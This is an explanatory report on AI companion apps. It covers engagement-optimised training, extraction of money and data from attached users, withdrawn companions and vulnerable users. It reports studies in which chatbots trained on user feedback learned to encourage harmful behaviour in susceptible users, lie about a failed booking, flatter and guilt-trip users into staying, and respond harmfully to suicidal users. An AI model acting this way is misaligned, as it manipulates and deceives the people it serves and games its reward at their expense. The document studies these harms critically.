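Researchers don't know how such pleas work in long relationships. De Freitas and colleagues studied people who had just met the chatbot and who said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Their comparison of 5 and 15 minutes can't show what happens over a year. Pleas might work better over time, since in the trial by Kirk and colleagues people became sadder at the end of conversations as the month went on. They might also become less effective as users learn to ignore a line they have read many times.

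The interviews show that strong pressure occurs in relationships lasting months, but not how often it occurs or how much longer it makes people stay. Chen and Hiniker spoke to only 16 people, some of whom had already posted publicly about their companions, and participants chose which parts of their chats to share. An operator could learn more by removing the pleas for a random half of its existing users. After six months, it could compare how many in each half had tried to cut down or delete the app, and how many had succeeded.

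## How engagement targets can produce manipulation that nobody intended

A companion may plead with users to stay even though no employee wrote or asked for such a plea. Its operator may want to help users, but benefit is slow to appear and hard to measure. Operators therefore tune their companions to a proxy for benefit that they can count, such as thumbs-ups, minutes of use or return visits. The trouble starts when a reply raises the proxy without helping the user.

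### How selection works

1. The operator picks a target that it can measure, such as whether the user sends another message.
2. It trains a second model, called a reward model, on past conversations to predict how well a reply will do on that target.
3. The companion drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest score. Alternatively, the operator uses the scores to retrain the companion, which then writes more replies like the high-scoring ones.
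4. The operator gives the new version to a random group of users while others keep the old one (an A/B test), and releases whichever has the better numbers.

None of these steps requires anyone to ask why a reply scored well. An interesting question and a guilt trip both tend to get an answer, so both count as successes.

Suppose that one draft in ten is a guilt trip and that guilt trips always score highest. A companion that sends the highest-scoring of four drafts will send a guilt trip 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If it picks from 16 drafts, the figure is 81%. The rate rises because the operator has the companion choose from more drafts, even though each draft is no more likely to be a guilt trip than before.

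Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. When the selection is weak, the result is roughly:

change in how often a behaviour occurs ≈ strength of selection × covariance of the behaviour and the reward

The covariance is positive if replies with the behaviour tend to score higher than replies without it. To see how often this happens with flattery, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Stronger selection then produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others. Selection can therefore also make a model more honest if honest replies score higher, but it can't amplify a behaviour that never appears in the model's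 replies.

### The Chai experiment

The companion app Chai is an early example with real users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot built on GPT-J, a small language model tuned on novels because tuning on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one that a reward model scored highest.

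The researchers compared three reward models over 30 days, each with a different group of new users. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a different one, and the third predicted both. The table shows the change relative to having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
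|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The target that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back, so two measures can favour different replies even when both are commercial. In other tests, conversations grew by up to 70%.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk longer and return are enjoying themselves. They didn't measure wellbeing or report how the chosen replies differed, so the extra conversation could have come from better stories, clingier replies, or both. In the later farewell audit, Chai had the lowest share of manipulative replies among the apps that had any. Its models had probably changed by then, but the result is a reason to doubt that training on engagement always makes a companion clingy.

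### Simulated users who could be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when some users reward harmful replies. The researchers used language models to simulate the users, because an experiment on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful. They repeatedly retrained Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, on the simulated users' approval and disapproval.

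In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, using background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the rest appropriate advice. This earned more approval than treating everyone alike. The resulting model looked no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

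Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of their trips, which was a subtler form of manipulation.

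The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the study can't show how many real people would. It does show that training can teach a model to identify a susceptible minority of users if their messages reveal that they are susceptible. A companion that someone has confided in for a year has far more information about that person than the short descriptions in this experiment provided.

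### What live products have shown since

Engineers at Meta have since published two accounts of training on real users' reactions. In one, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's assistant to earn heart emojis, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

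People often give a heart as they leave, so this version learned to say goodbye more often. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, it sometimes answered a greeting with a farewell, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The type of distortion depends on the target, so an audit that checked only whether a companion tries to keep people from leaving would have missed this one.

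Meta also runs AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and explicitly trained them for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight versions released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

The one failure came from training too hard on the reward model. The new version's replies scored higher than the old version's on that model 70.7% of the time, but people used the new version 2.9% less. The team had also noticed that thumbs-ups cluster at the ends of conversations, where flattery is common, so it did not train directly on them, although it still used them to help choose training examples.

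These precautions protect engagement as much as they protect users. Nie and colleagues noticed the failed version partly because people used it less. A version that people used more because they had become dependent would have passed the same test. The characters did undergo safety checks, but none of the paper's main measures of reply quality, such as preachy tone, emoji use and needless refusals, tracks dependence or whether users were better off. A week is also too short for most such harm to appear.

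The clearest comparison of targets comes from Slingshot AI, the company behind the mental-health chatbot Ash. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, continued 1,500 real conversations with a simulated user, choosing Ash's replies according to different targets:

- Rewarding only replies that users agreed with achieved 95% of the rise in predicted retention that the company's preferred mix of 26 signals did. Targets of this kind also drew shorter messages. Users showed fewer signs of distress, but the researchers attribute this to people confiding less, not feeling better.
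- Rewarding long messages from users produced more distress and rumination.
- Rewarding signs of therapeutic progress gave users more insights but also more negative feelings, and barely changed predicted retention.

An operator that compared these versions on retention alone would have chosen the agreeable chatbot over the one that produced the most insight. The 26-signal mix raised positive feelings without increasing distress, and a model trained on it also improved retention among real users. The comparison used simulated users and a model's predictions of who would return. In earlier tests, those predictions were in the right direction in 86% of the cases where the simulated and real results both showed a clear change.

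Long conversations can be a warning sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Conversations tended to run much longer after a message expressing romantic interest, and chatbots claimed to be sentient more often in long conversations. Either kind of message could be a cause of the length or a result of it, but a reward model trained on session length would learn to favour both kinds either way.

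### The flattering GPT-4o update

In the best-known case, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

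The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

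The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It had also promised, in its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

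Because so much changed at once, the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The episode is better evidence about the decision to release the update, which the live test favoured because the people in it liked being flattered.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted this result, but *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that attachment, at least, is a predictable consequence of optimising systems for warmth and continued engagement. It also argues that companies that build such systems and then blame dependency on misuse are protecting themselves legally rather than meeting an ethical obligation.

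### One goodbye, three targets

In a hypothetical example, the operator of an AI companion called Teasel has it give 100,000 new users a plain reply whenever they say goodbye, "Good night, sleep well." Another 100,000 get a hook, "Wait, I never told you what I decided about us." In each group, 90,000 people have a busy social life and 10,000 are lonely.

After 90 days, 30% of the sociable users who got the plain answer are still using Teasel, compared with 28% of those who got the hook, which some found irritating. Among the lonely users, the figures are 50% with the plain answer and 60% with the hook. The operator also asks everyone who started, including those who have left, whether Teasel has done them good.

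| Target | Plain answer | Hook | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average session | 20 minutes | 21 minutes | Hook |
| Still using Teasel after 90 days | 32.0% | 31.2% | Plain answer |
| Say that it has done them good | 55% | 48% | Plain answer |

A team that trains on session length will adopt the hook, while a team that looks at retention will narrowly reject it, mainly because of its effect on sociable users. The hook keeps an additional 1,000 lonely users but causes an additional 1,800 sociable users to leave.

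If lonely people made up a fifth of Teasel's users instead of a tenth, the hook would also win on retention, by 34.4% to 34.0%, even though nobody's reaction to either message had changed. With these numbers, the hook has higher retention whenever more than one user in six is lonely, so this target gives the least protection in products that attract the largest share of lonely people.

### Whether losing customers is punishment enough

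Some people would expect the market to solve this problem, because a company that depends on subscriptions and its reputation should lose money when manipulated customers cancel, complain and warn their friends.

This does happen. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, and Meta's overtrained version lost engagement. In the farewell experiments, openly needy pleas made people more inclined to quit. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who noticed sycophancy stopped chatting with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. Many of them believed that companies had made it flattering on purpose, a belief that probably hurts those companies' reputations.

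But customers can punish manipulation only if they notice it, mind it and are able to leave. The GPT-4o update was easy to notice because it flattered many people at once. By contrast, the fear-of-missing-out hook had no clear effect on people's intention to quit, and attached users may stay even when they mind.

Retention figures reveal manipulation only if enough users leave because of it. If a companion manipulates 2% of its users and every one of them quits, retention falls by at most two percentage points, which a better voice feature could offset. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, susceptible users approved of the harmful replies rather than complaining, so the training kept producing them.

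Market pressure works best against crude manipulation that affects many users who have good alternatives. It is weak against manipulation that works only on a few users who are attached to their companion, and it can reward the operator for keeping those users.

### How pricing changes the pull

How an operator charges affects which replies are profitable. If a hook gets a departing user to send a few more messages, those messages cost a flat-fee operator money, give an ad-funded operator a little more advertising space to sell, and bring in revenue for an operator that charges per message.

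Charging per message creates the most direct incentive for cliffhangers, quarrels and answers split in two. Apps with a free daily message allowance come close to charging per message. Chen and Hiniker describe such dialogue limits as one way companion platforms are learning to make money from interaction.

Chen and Hiniker link advertising on older online platforms to the spread of designs that capture attention. The company behind an ad-funded companion gains when a notification brings someone back for five minutes, even if that person had nothing to say.

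A subscription is the revenue model most likely to match the user's interests, because people who benefit have a reason to renew. But people who feel guilty about leaving also have a reason to renew, so the pressure toward manipulation is strongest around cancellation.

These differences follow from what each operator earns, and experiments haven't yet shown how large they are in practice. Even at a company that sells subscriptions, engineers may not train on renewals, because those take a month to arrive and session lengths are available the same day. Irvine and colleagues regarded retention as the overall commercial goal but found it slow and expensive to measure. They generally ran the 30-day test only on reward models that had already beaten the previous best on conversation length. A reply style that shortened chats but brought more people back would have failed before anyone measured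 its retention.

### Changing the target

One alternative is to ask users later whether the companion has done them good. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that ratings from single sessions favour replies that soothe people in the moment, often by agreeing with them. *RLHS* (2025) tested a remedy in which evaluators judged advice only after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Models trained on these later judgments were more useful than models trained on immediate ones, and satisfaction stayed high. But the tests involved an AI consultant, and the consequences of a bad purchase are easier to simulate than those of a year of companionship.

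Late judgments are also hard to train on. A user who gives one rating after 90 days may have received thousands of replies, and the rating doesn't show which of them helped. Zhu and colleagues had this problem with return visits, because their predictions of who would come back barely differed from one possible reply to another. Operators could avoid this problem by using late judgments to choose between whole versions of a companion, as in the Teasel example, rather than to score single replies. They would need to include ratings from people who had left, because otherwise a version could improve its rating by driving away users who dislike it.

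Another possibility is to keep the existing target and subtract points for known faults. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest such correction that stops training from increasing agreement with users' mistakes:

corrected reward = original reward − penalty × agreement with the mistake

An operator could apply the same approach to emotional pressure by deducting points for each engagement hook that an automated judge like the one in *EUDAIMONIA* finds. But training will also reinforce manipulation that the judge misses. When Williams and colleagues used a filter, the model advised a user not to travel instead of lying about a booking. People would therefore still have to read samples of the conversations.

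Mixing many signals, as Zhu and colleagues did, makes it harder for one bad habit to dominate. But when they trained a model more aggressively on their mixed target, its replies more than doubled in length without adding much, and simulated users disengaged more often.

The simplest change would be to bar operators from using session length in training. It is the target that most obviously rewards clinging, and users would lose little without it. The ban would have to cover A/B tests as well, since an operator that releases whichever version keeps people longest is still selecting for length. Operators could still measure session length to plan their computing needs or to spot users who are awake at four every morning.

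Such a ban would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which involved ratings rather than minutes, and an operator could still train on return visits or messages sent. Banning all of these signals would go too far, because they also indicate quality. A person who keeps asking for a different reply is usually dissatisfied, and one who never returns can't benefit. A narrower rule would let operators train on these signals but forbid them to release a version solely because it increased engagement. They would also need evidence that users, including the most attached ones, were no worse off.

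## Taking money, data and access from attached users

Operators gain little from long conversations until they turn users' attachment into income. Some ways of doing this are fair, but others are extraction, which means gaining money, data or time through a user's attachment on terms the user would refuse if they understood them. Chen and Hiniker describe a similar class of designs, which they call "relationship-based deceptive patterns", that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships so that users act to benefit the product instead of themselves.

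A high price alone isn't extraction. Voice calls cost more to run than text, and someone who enjoys them may gladly pay $20 a month. Sentimental purchases can be fair too. A user who buys her character a $3 scarf because she likes dressing the character up gets what she paid for.

Suppose instead that the companion says it has been cold all week and asks whether she still cares. The scarf and the price are the same, but she is now paying to end a worry the product caused. She would probably refuse if the operator disclosed beside the message that it uses such complaints to sell scarves. One sign of extraction is therefore a payment that only relieves a discomfort the operator created.

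### Paywalls, gifts and tokens

In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and two youth organisations, Encode and the Young People's Alliance, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to investigate Replika. Encode accused the app of exploiting users for "their time, money, and personal data". Replika charged for romantic and sexual role-play. According to Museum of Failure's *Replika AI COMPANION*, the complaint alleges that the chatbot put sexually enticing content into conversations to win subscribers, and users reported being "teased" into paying.

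Charging for romance can be honest if users know what the paid version contains. Film services also show customers titles they can't watch without upgrading. The alleged teasing is different because the advertisement looks like a sign of affection from a character the user is fond of, and it appears when the user is responding to that character.

The US government has already sued a company over a similar method used without an AI companion. After a referral from the FTC, it alleged that the company behind Sendit, a messaging app for children and young teenagers, sent users provocative and sometimes romantic messages, tricked them into thinking the messages came from people they knew, and profited from the deception. A case against a companion app would be harder, because its users usually know that software writes the messages. The complainants would have to show that users misunderstood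 why the software was flirting.

Charging for memory raises a different problem, because users supply the memories themselves. Long histories cost money to use, since the model has to process the stored notes each time it draws on them, so a fee that the operator announces on the first day is reasonable. But the price of Osprey, the invented companion, rose after a year, so users had to pay to keep memories they had helped to make.

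App shops can also hide what a gift costs. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that they all used virtual currencies, which users could spend on items for the character or on more and better AI-generated content. Suppose 500 coins cost $4.99 and a bouquet costs 180 coins. The buyer has to work out that a bouquet costs about $1.80. After buying two, she has 140 coins left, which she can't use unless she finds something cheaper or buys another pack.

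One of the apps, Linky, also let users spend its currency on random draws for cards of varying rarity. If each draw cost $1 and had a 2% chance of producing the card a user wanted, getting that card would cost $50 on average, and about one user in eight would still not have it after 100 draws. The draws work much like slot machines, except that the prize can be connected to a character the user loves.

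In reviews included in the same evaluation, users complain of missing prices, subscriptions they couldn't cancel and features that never arrived. Angry customers are more likely to write reviews, so the reviews don't show how common these faults are. They also don't show how much spending users regret. An operator could measure this by offering a full refund on every gift for a month after purchase and counting the requests.

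### How well a chatbot can ask for money

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. Participants chatted by text with either the AI or a canvasser, usually for about ten minutes, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated before making the same choice.

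The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence above the control group's, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give than the canvassers, and its donors gave more each. The AI had not built a long friendship with participants, and the researchers had told it to use facts about the charity's work, not guilt. Participants still rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers.

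The stakes were low, since participants were giving away £1 they had just received. The researchers had also not told them whether they were talking to a person. About four and a half months later, participants got another £1 to divide, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. This is only slightly reassuring about companions, because they can ask again the next day.

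Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were strangers, and that the AI may not keep its advantage when competing with someone the audience already trusts. A companion that someone has used for a year may itself be that trusted partner. Their study can't show how much more money such a companion would raise. But in the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, people who had chatted with an AI for a week were more willing to install an app for it than for a human partner.

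Users can't be expected to protect themselves by spotting false claims. In the same researchers' experiments on political opinions, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their conversation partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match).

The danger is greater if the companion can also make payments. A user normally sees the price at checkout and has a moment to reconsider, but software with access to her bank card can skip this step. Suppose she tells her companion in March that it may buy "little things for us", and after a quarrel in June it begins ordering itself a $15 virtual present every week. Each order fits the permission she gave, but together they cost her $780 a year.

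When a companion buys itself a present with the user's money, it acts as her agent while its operator is the seller. Her general permission to make purchases shouldn't cover this. The operator should ask her to confirm each payment it would receive on a separate screen that shows the price in ordinary currency and has no message from the character. Buying train tickets for her would be different, because the operator has no reason to prefer one train unless it earns a commission.

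### What users confide

The clearest way to extract data from users is to promise them confidentiality falsely. A user who tells her companion about a miscarriage may expect it to remember and to keep the secret, but the operator decides whether it does. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) and allied groups complained that Character.AI and Meta AI Studio allowed "therapy bots" to falsely claim professional licences and falsely promise confidentiality. A language model can easily produce such a promise because real therapists make it and the character is imitating one. But the promise doesn't change the company's privacy policy, so the user discloses her secret without the protection she was promised.

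In the best-known action over a companion's handling of data, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. According to *Hot Bot Turns Cold*, the authority found in its notice that Luka, the company behind the app, had broken European transparency rules. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for using the data without a valid legal basis, explaining its practices poorly and not checking users' ages. The decision rests on ordinary privacy law, so it doesn't settle whether someone can freely consent to data collection by a product they have come to love.

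If a woman tells a companion that she has slept badly since her divorce, it can ask the next evening whether she got any rest, which is presumably why she told it. The operator could also use the remark to choose which advertisements to show her. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would begin using people's conversations with its AI to personalise posts and advertisements in most countries, though it said it would leave out topics such as health, religion and sexual orientation.

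An operator can exploit the remark without showing it to anyone else, for example by offering her an annual subscription late on a night when she can't sleep. The operator can still truthfully promise never to sell her data, and privacy rules that cover only sales and sharing would not apply.

Data is harder to give back than money because the operator can't easily remove what a model has learned from a conversation. Users also often confide details about other people, such as a husband's drinking, and those people never agreed to the operator's terms.

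Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent design", in which a companion tells users on request what it remembers and what it is trying to do. An operator could also list every way it uses a memory and let users switch off each one. If many users switched off advertising but kept follow-up questions, the operator would know that they had accepted the advertising only because they hadn't known about it.

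### Altered and withdrawn companions

Operators control access to the companion as well as the price and the data. When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, a user named Butterworth had been with his companion, Lily Rose, for three years and had "married" her in the app. She suddenly started rebuffing him, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). Users described their companions as "cold" and "lobotomized", and some reacted as though the companion had died. In March, Luka restored the old version for users who had joined before February.

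The companion app Soulmate closed later that year. Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, questioned 58 users in the days around the shutdown. Most experienced it as a death, either metaphorical or literal, and most coped by saving the companion's persona to recreate it on another service. Nguyen and colleagues note that some of those affected reported anxiety and trouble sleeping. Others were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse University. Users who volunteer to answer questions about a loss may feel it more strongly than others.

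OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a general assistant, from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

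OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire the model on February 13. Business customers kept it in their custom chatbots for another seven weeks, according to an OpenAI help page. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, who could no longer choose GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among paying users.

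*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzed 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Among those that made demands, 46% wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access and only 1% wanted compensation or similar redress. An AI model sorted the posts, and humans have so far checked only how it classified the reasons, in a sample of 200. The hashtag also selects for people who objected, so the figures describe the protesters rather than GPT-4o users in general.

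In July 2026, new Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence led two large chatbots to drop their companion features. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that Alibaba's Qwen ended its companions at once, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move theirs to a sister app. One woman had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a companion modelled on her former boyfriend. She moved it to the sister app and also paid for a copy elsewhere, but neither felt the same. She told Sixth Tone she would "be very willing to pay" if Doubao brought the feature back for a fee.

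### The hold-up problem

Economists call it a "hold-up problem" when one side makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other side then demands new terms. For example, once a supplier has built a factory beside its only customer, the customer can insist on lower prices because the supplier can't move the factory.

An AI companion's user invests time, confidences and affection, most of which she can't take to a competitor. Her position can be written as a simple formula:

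highest price she will pay = rival's price + (value of her companion − value of the rival)

Suppose that a rival charges $10 a month. The table shows what an operator could charge before she leaves.

| | Her companion is worth | The rival is worth | Highest price she will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | $15 | $15 | $10 |
| After a year | $30 | $15 | $25 |
| After a year, if she can take her memories | $30 | $24 | $16 |

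On the first day, competition keeps the price at $10. A year later, the operator could charge the user $25 without improving the product, but only $16 if she could take her memories with her. Wu cites a similar argument by Engels that people who can't move their data have less bargaining power when a platform changes its prices or services.

The extra value comes partly from the operator's memory system and partly from what the user has confided over the year. The operator can charge for a better system from the start, when people are still free to compare products. But the same system would be worth little if the user had never told it anything, and a price of $25 gives all the extra value to the operator.

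Companies that expect high profits later may compete for new users with cheap or free first months, as happens in other markets, which gives users some of the money back in advance. This is a poor bargain for the people most at risk, because users who become attached pay for the discounts of those who lose interest after a month. To judge the offer properly, new users would also have to predict how attached they will become.

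An operator can use the same power without changing its price, by adding advertisements or giving attached users a worse model. One Doubao user gave up on the sister app partly because it had advertisements and its characters kept breaking character. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch from the model a user had picked to another one when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, but users who were paying for GPT-4o could no longer be sure of getting it in the conversations where they might value it most.

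These cases show that attachment gives operators power, but none is good evidence that an operator deliberately withdrew access to make attached users pay. ByteDance removed its companions because of new rules, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o after a protest. Still, free users who wanted GPT-4o back in August 2025 had to start paying for it, so the effect on them was much the same as if OpenAI had intended this.

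### A price rise, a safety update and a bankruptcy

Imagine that a companion called Yarrow costs $10 a month. The company's computing costs rise, so it gives all users 60 days' notice that the price will rise to $12. This is an ordinary price rise. New customers must also pay $12, and they aren't attached to Yarrow and can choose a rival, so the company can't raise the price much further without losing them.

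If Yarrow instead charged $25 to anyone who had stayed a year while advertising $10 to newcomers, the extra $15 would be a charge for attachment. Sixty days' notice wouldn't solve the problem, because a user who can't take her memories to another service would still lose them by leaving. Charging new and existing users the same price would protect her better, but only until an operator stops seeking new customers and tries to earn what it can from existing ones.

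A safety update that ends a romance should be judged differently. Suppose Yarrow discovers that its romantic characters encourage some suicidal users to see death as a way of being together. It should remove that behaviour immediately, even though thousands of other users will lose a relationship that was doing them no harm. The change isn't extraction, because Yarrow gains nothing from the users who lose those relationships.

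Butterworth learned of Replika's new policy when Lily Rose turned him down, so a business decision came across as a personal rejection. An operator should explain such a change in its own name rather than the companion's, and refund anyone who prepaid for the lost feature. It should also remove no more than the danger requires, keeping the companion's name, memories and manner if these are harmless. If it later sells the romance back at a higher price with no added protection, users have good reason to doubt that safety was the motive.

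A bankrupt operator that can't pay for computing can't keep a companion app running for its users' sake, so it has to close or sell. Closing for lack of money doesn't exploit anyone, but in a sale, like Character.AI's, the users' attachment is part of what the buyer is paying for. The buyer expects that attached users will probably stay, and may then raise prices to recover the cost.

At that point, an operator is unlikely to be able to keep a promise of notice unless it has already set the money aside. If Yarrow costs $500,000 a month to run, a 60-day closing period requires about $1 million that creditors can't touch. Copies of users' memories cost much less to provide because they are mostly text. Users who can download them at any time have this protection before the operator runs into trouble. Before a sale, the operator should also let each user choose whether to transfer or delete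 their account.

### Leaving with something and ending well

A useful export would contain the chat history, the companion's saved notes and the instructions that define its persona, in a format that other services can read. It can't include the model itself, and a different model given the same memories can produce a companion that remembers everything but sounds wrong. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users built their own versions of GPT-4o before its retirement. But the most recent fixed version that OpenAI offered to developers dated from November 2024, and Wu notes that there was no fixed version of the later GPT-4o that people had been talking to in ChatGPT.

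Export can also prolong grief. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 posts from five Reddit communities. Many users thought of their companion as separate from the company and the software that ran it, so they believed they could rescue it by moving its "essence" elsewhere. People who saw the loss as reversible tended to keep trying to repair it. One loaded saved conversations and letters into new systems, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and called the cycle an addiction.

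In the posts, people who accepted that the companion had gone were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on, and those who chose to end it themselves showed more closure. The posts can't prove that a clear ending causes recovery, since people already coping well may have found it easier to accept the loss. They are still a reason to pair an export with an honest statement of what it can't restore. The export should remain available, because removing it would take bargaining power from every user to spare some of them a painful search.

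Poonsiriwong and colleagues also designed a companion shaped like a cloud, with a limited lifespan that users know about from the start. It is meant to help them practise social skills to use in relationships with people. This could suit someone who wants help through a difficult year, but it would be cruel to impose it on a housebound user who wants lasting company.

When an established companion has to close, the operator should do it gradually, by announcing the dates well ahead and keeping the character's usual manner until the last day, so that users can save what they want and say goodbye. Making the character a little colder each week would leave people wondering what they had done wrong and whether they could fix it. None of these studies compared notice periods, so they don't show whether two weeks is enough or three months is better. The operator should stop selling gifts and annual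 plans as soon as it announces the closure, because some users would pay almost anything in the final week.

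## Vulnerable users and the protection they are owed

A user with a job, friends and no history of illness can still become vulnerable. In her companion's final week, she may be willing to pay almost anything because she is about to lose something she loves. Safeguards meant only for children or people with a mental illness would not cover her.

### Groups and states

People can be vulnerable because they belong to a group at higher risk, such as children, isolated older people or people with a mental illness. They can also be vulnerable because of their current state, such as grief, a suicidal crisis or a sleepless night after a quarrel.

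People usually belong to a vulnerable group for years, so an operator can plan protections in advance, for instance by giving every child an account without romantic characters. But the operator first has to find out who belongs to the group, which means collecting facts that people may want to keep private. Group membership is also an imprecise guide to how much protection a person needs. An 80-year-old widow with a large family and long experience of sales tricks may need less than her 30-year-old grandson, whose wife has just left him.

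A user can become vulnerable halfway through a conversation and recover by morning. No account setting can anticipate this, so the companion has to detect it from what the user writes and adjust immediately. The adjustment should also wear off. A man who wrote about his father's death in March probably doesn't want the companion to still be offering condolences in November.

Temporary vulnerability affects many more people over time than a count on any one day suggests. Suppose 1% of users are in a serious crisis at any time, and each crisis lasts a month. Over a year, about 12% of users would go through one (12 × 1%), assuming nobody has two. A safeguard limited to a fixed list of users in crisis on one day would miss everyone whose crisis began later.

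*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of vulnerability. It used questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness to estimate each user's standing risk. It separately labelled individual messages that expressed distress, asked for help with a personal struggle or stated a significant belief about the user or the world.

### How chatbots respond to a suicidal crisis

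Researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, and the research organisation FAR.AI tested how chatbots treat people in the most dangerous of these states (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*). A language model played six fictional users, including two teenagers, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow, in 20-turn conversations with the public versions of six products. In half of the conversations the user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other half the user had a plan.

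Three Character.AI characters brought the total to eight set-ups and 960 conversations. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as shaming the user, endorsing hopeless beliefs, encouraging the user to act or drawing them away from other people. A reply could receive several labels.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful labels | Average labels per conversation |
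|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 15.1 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

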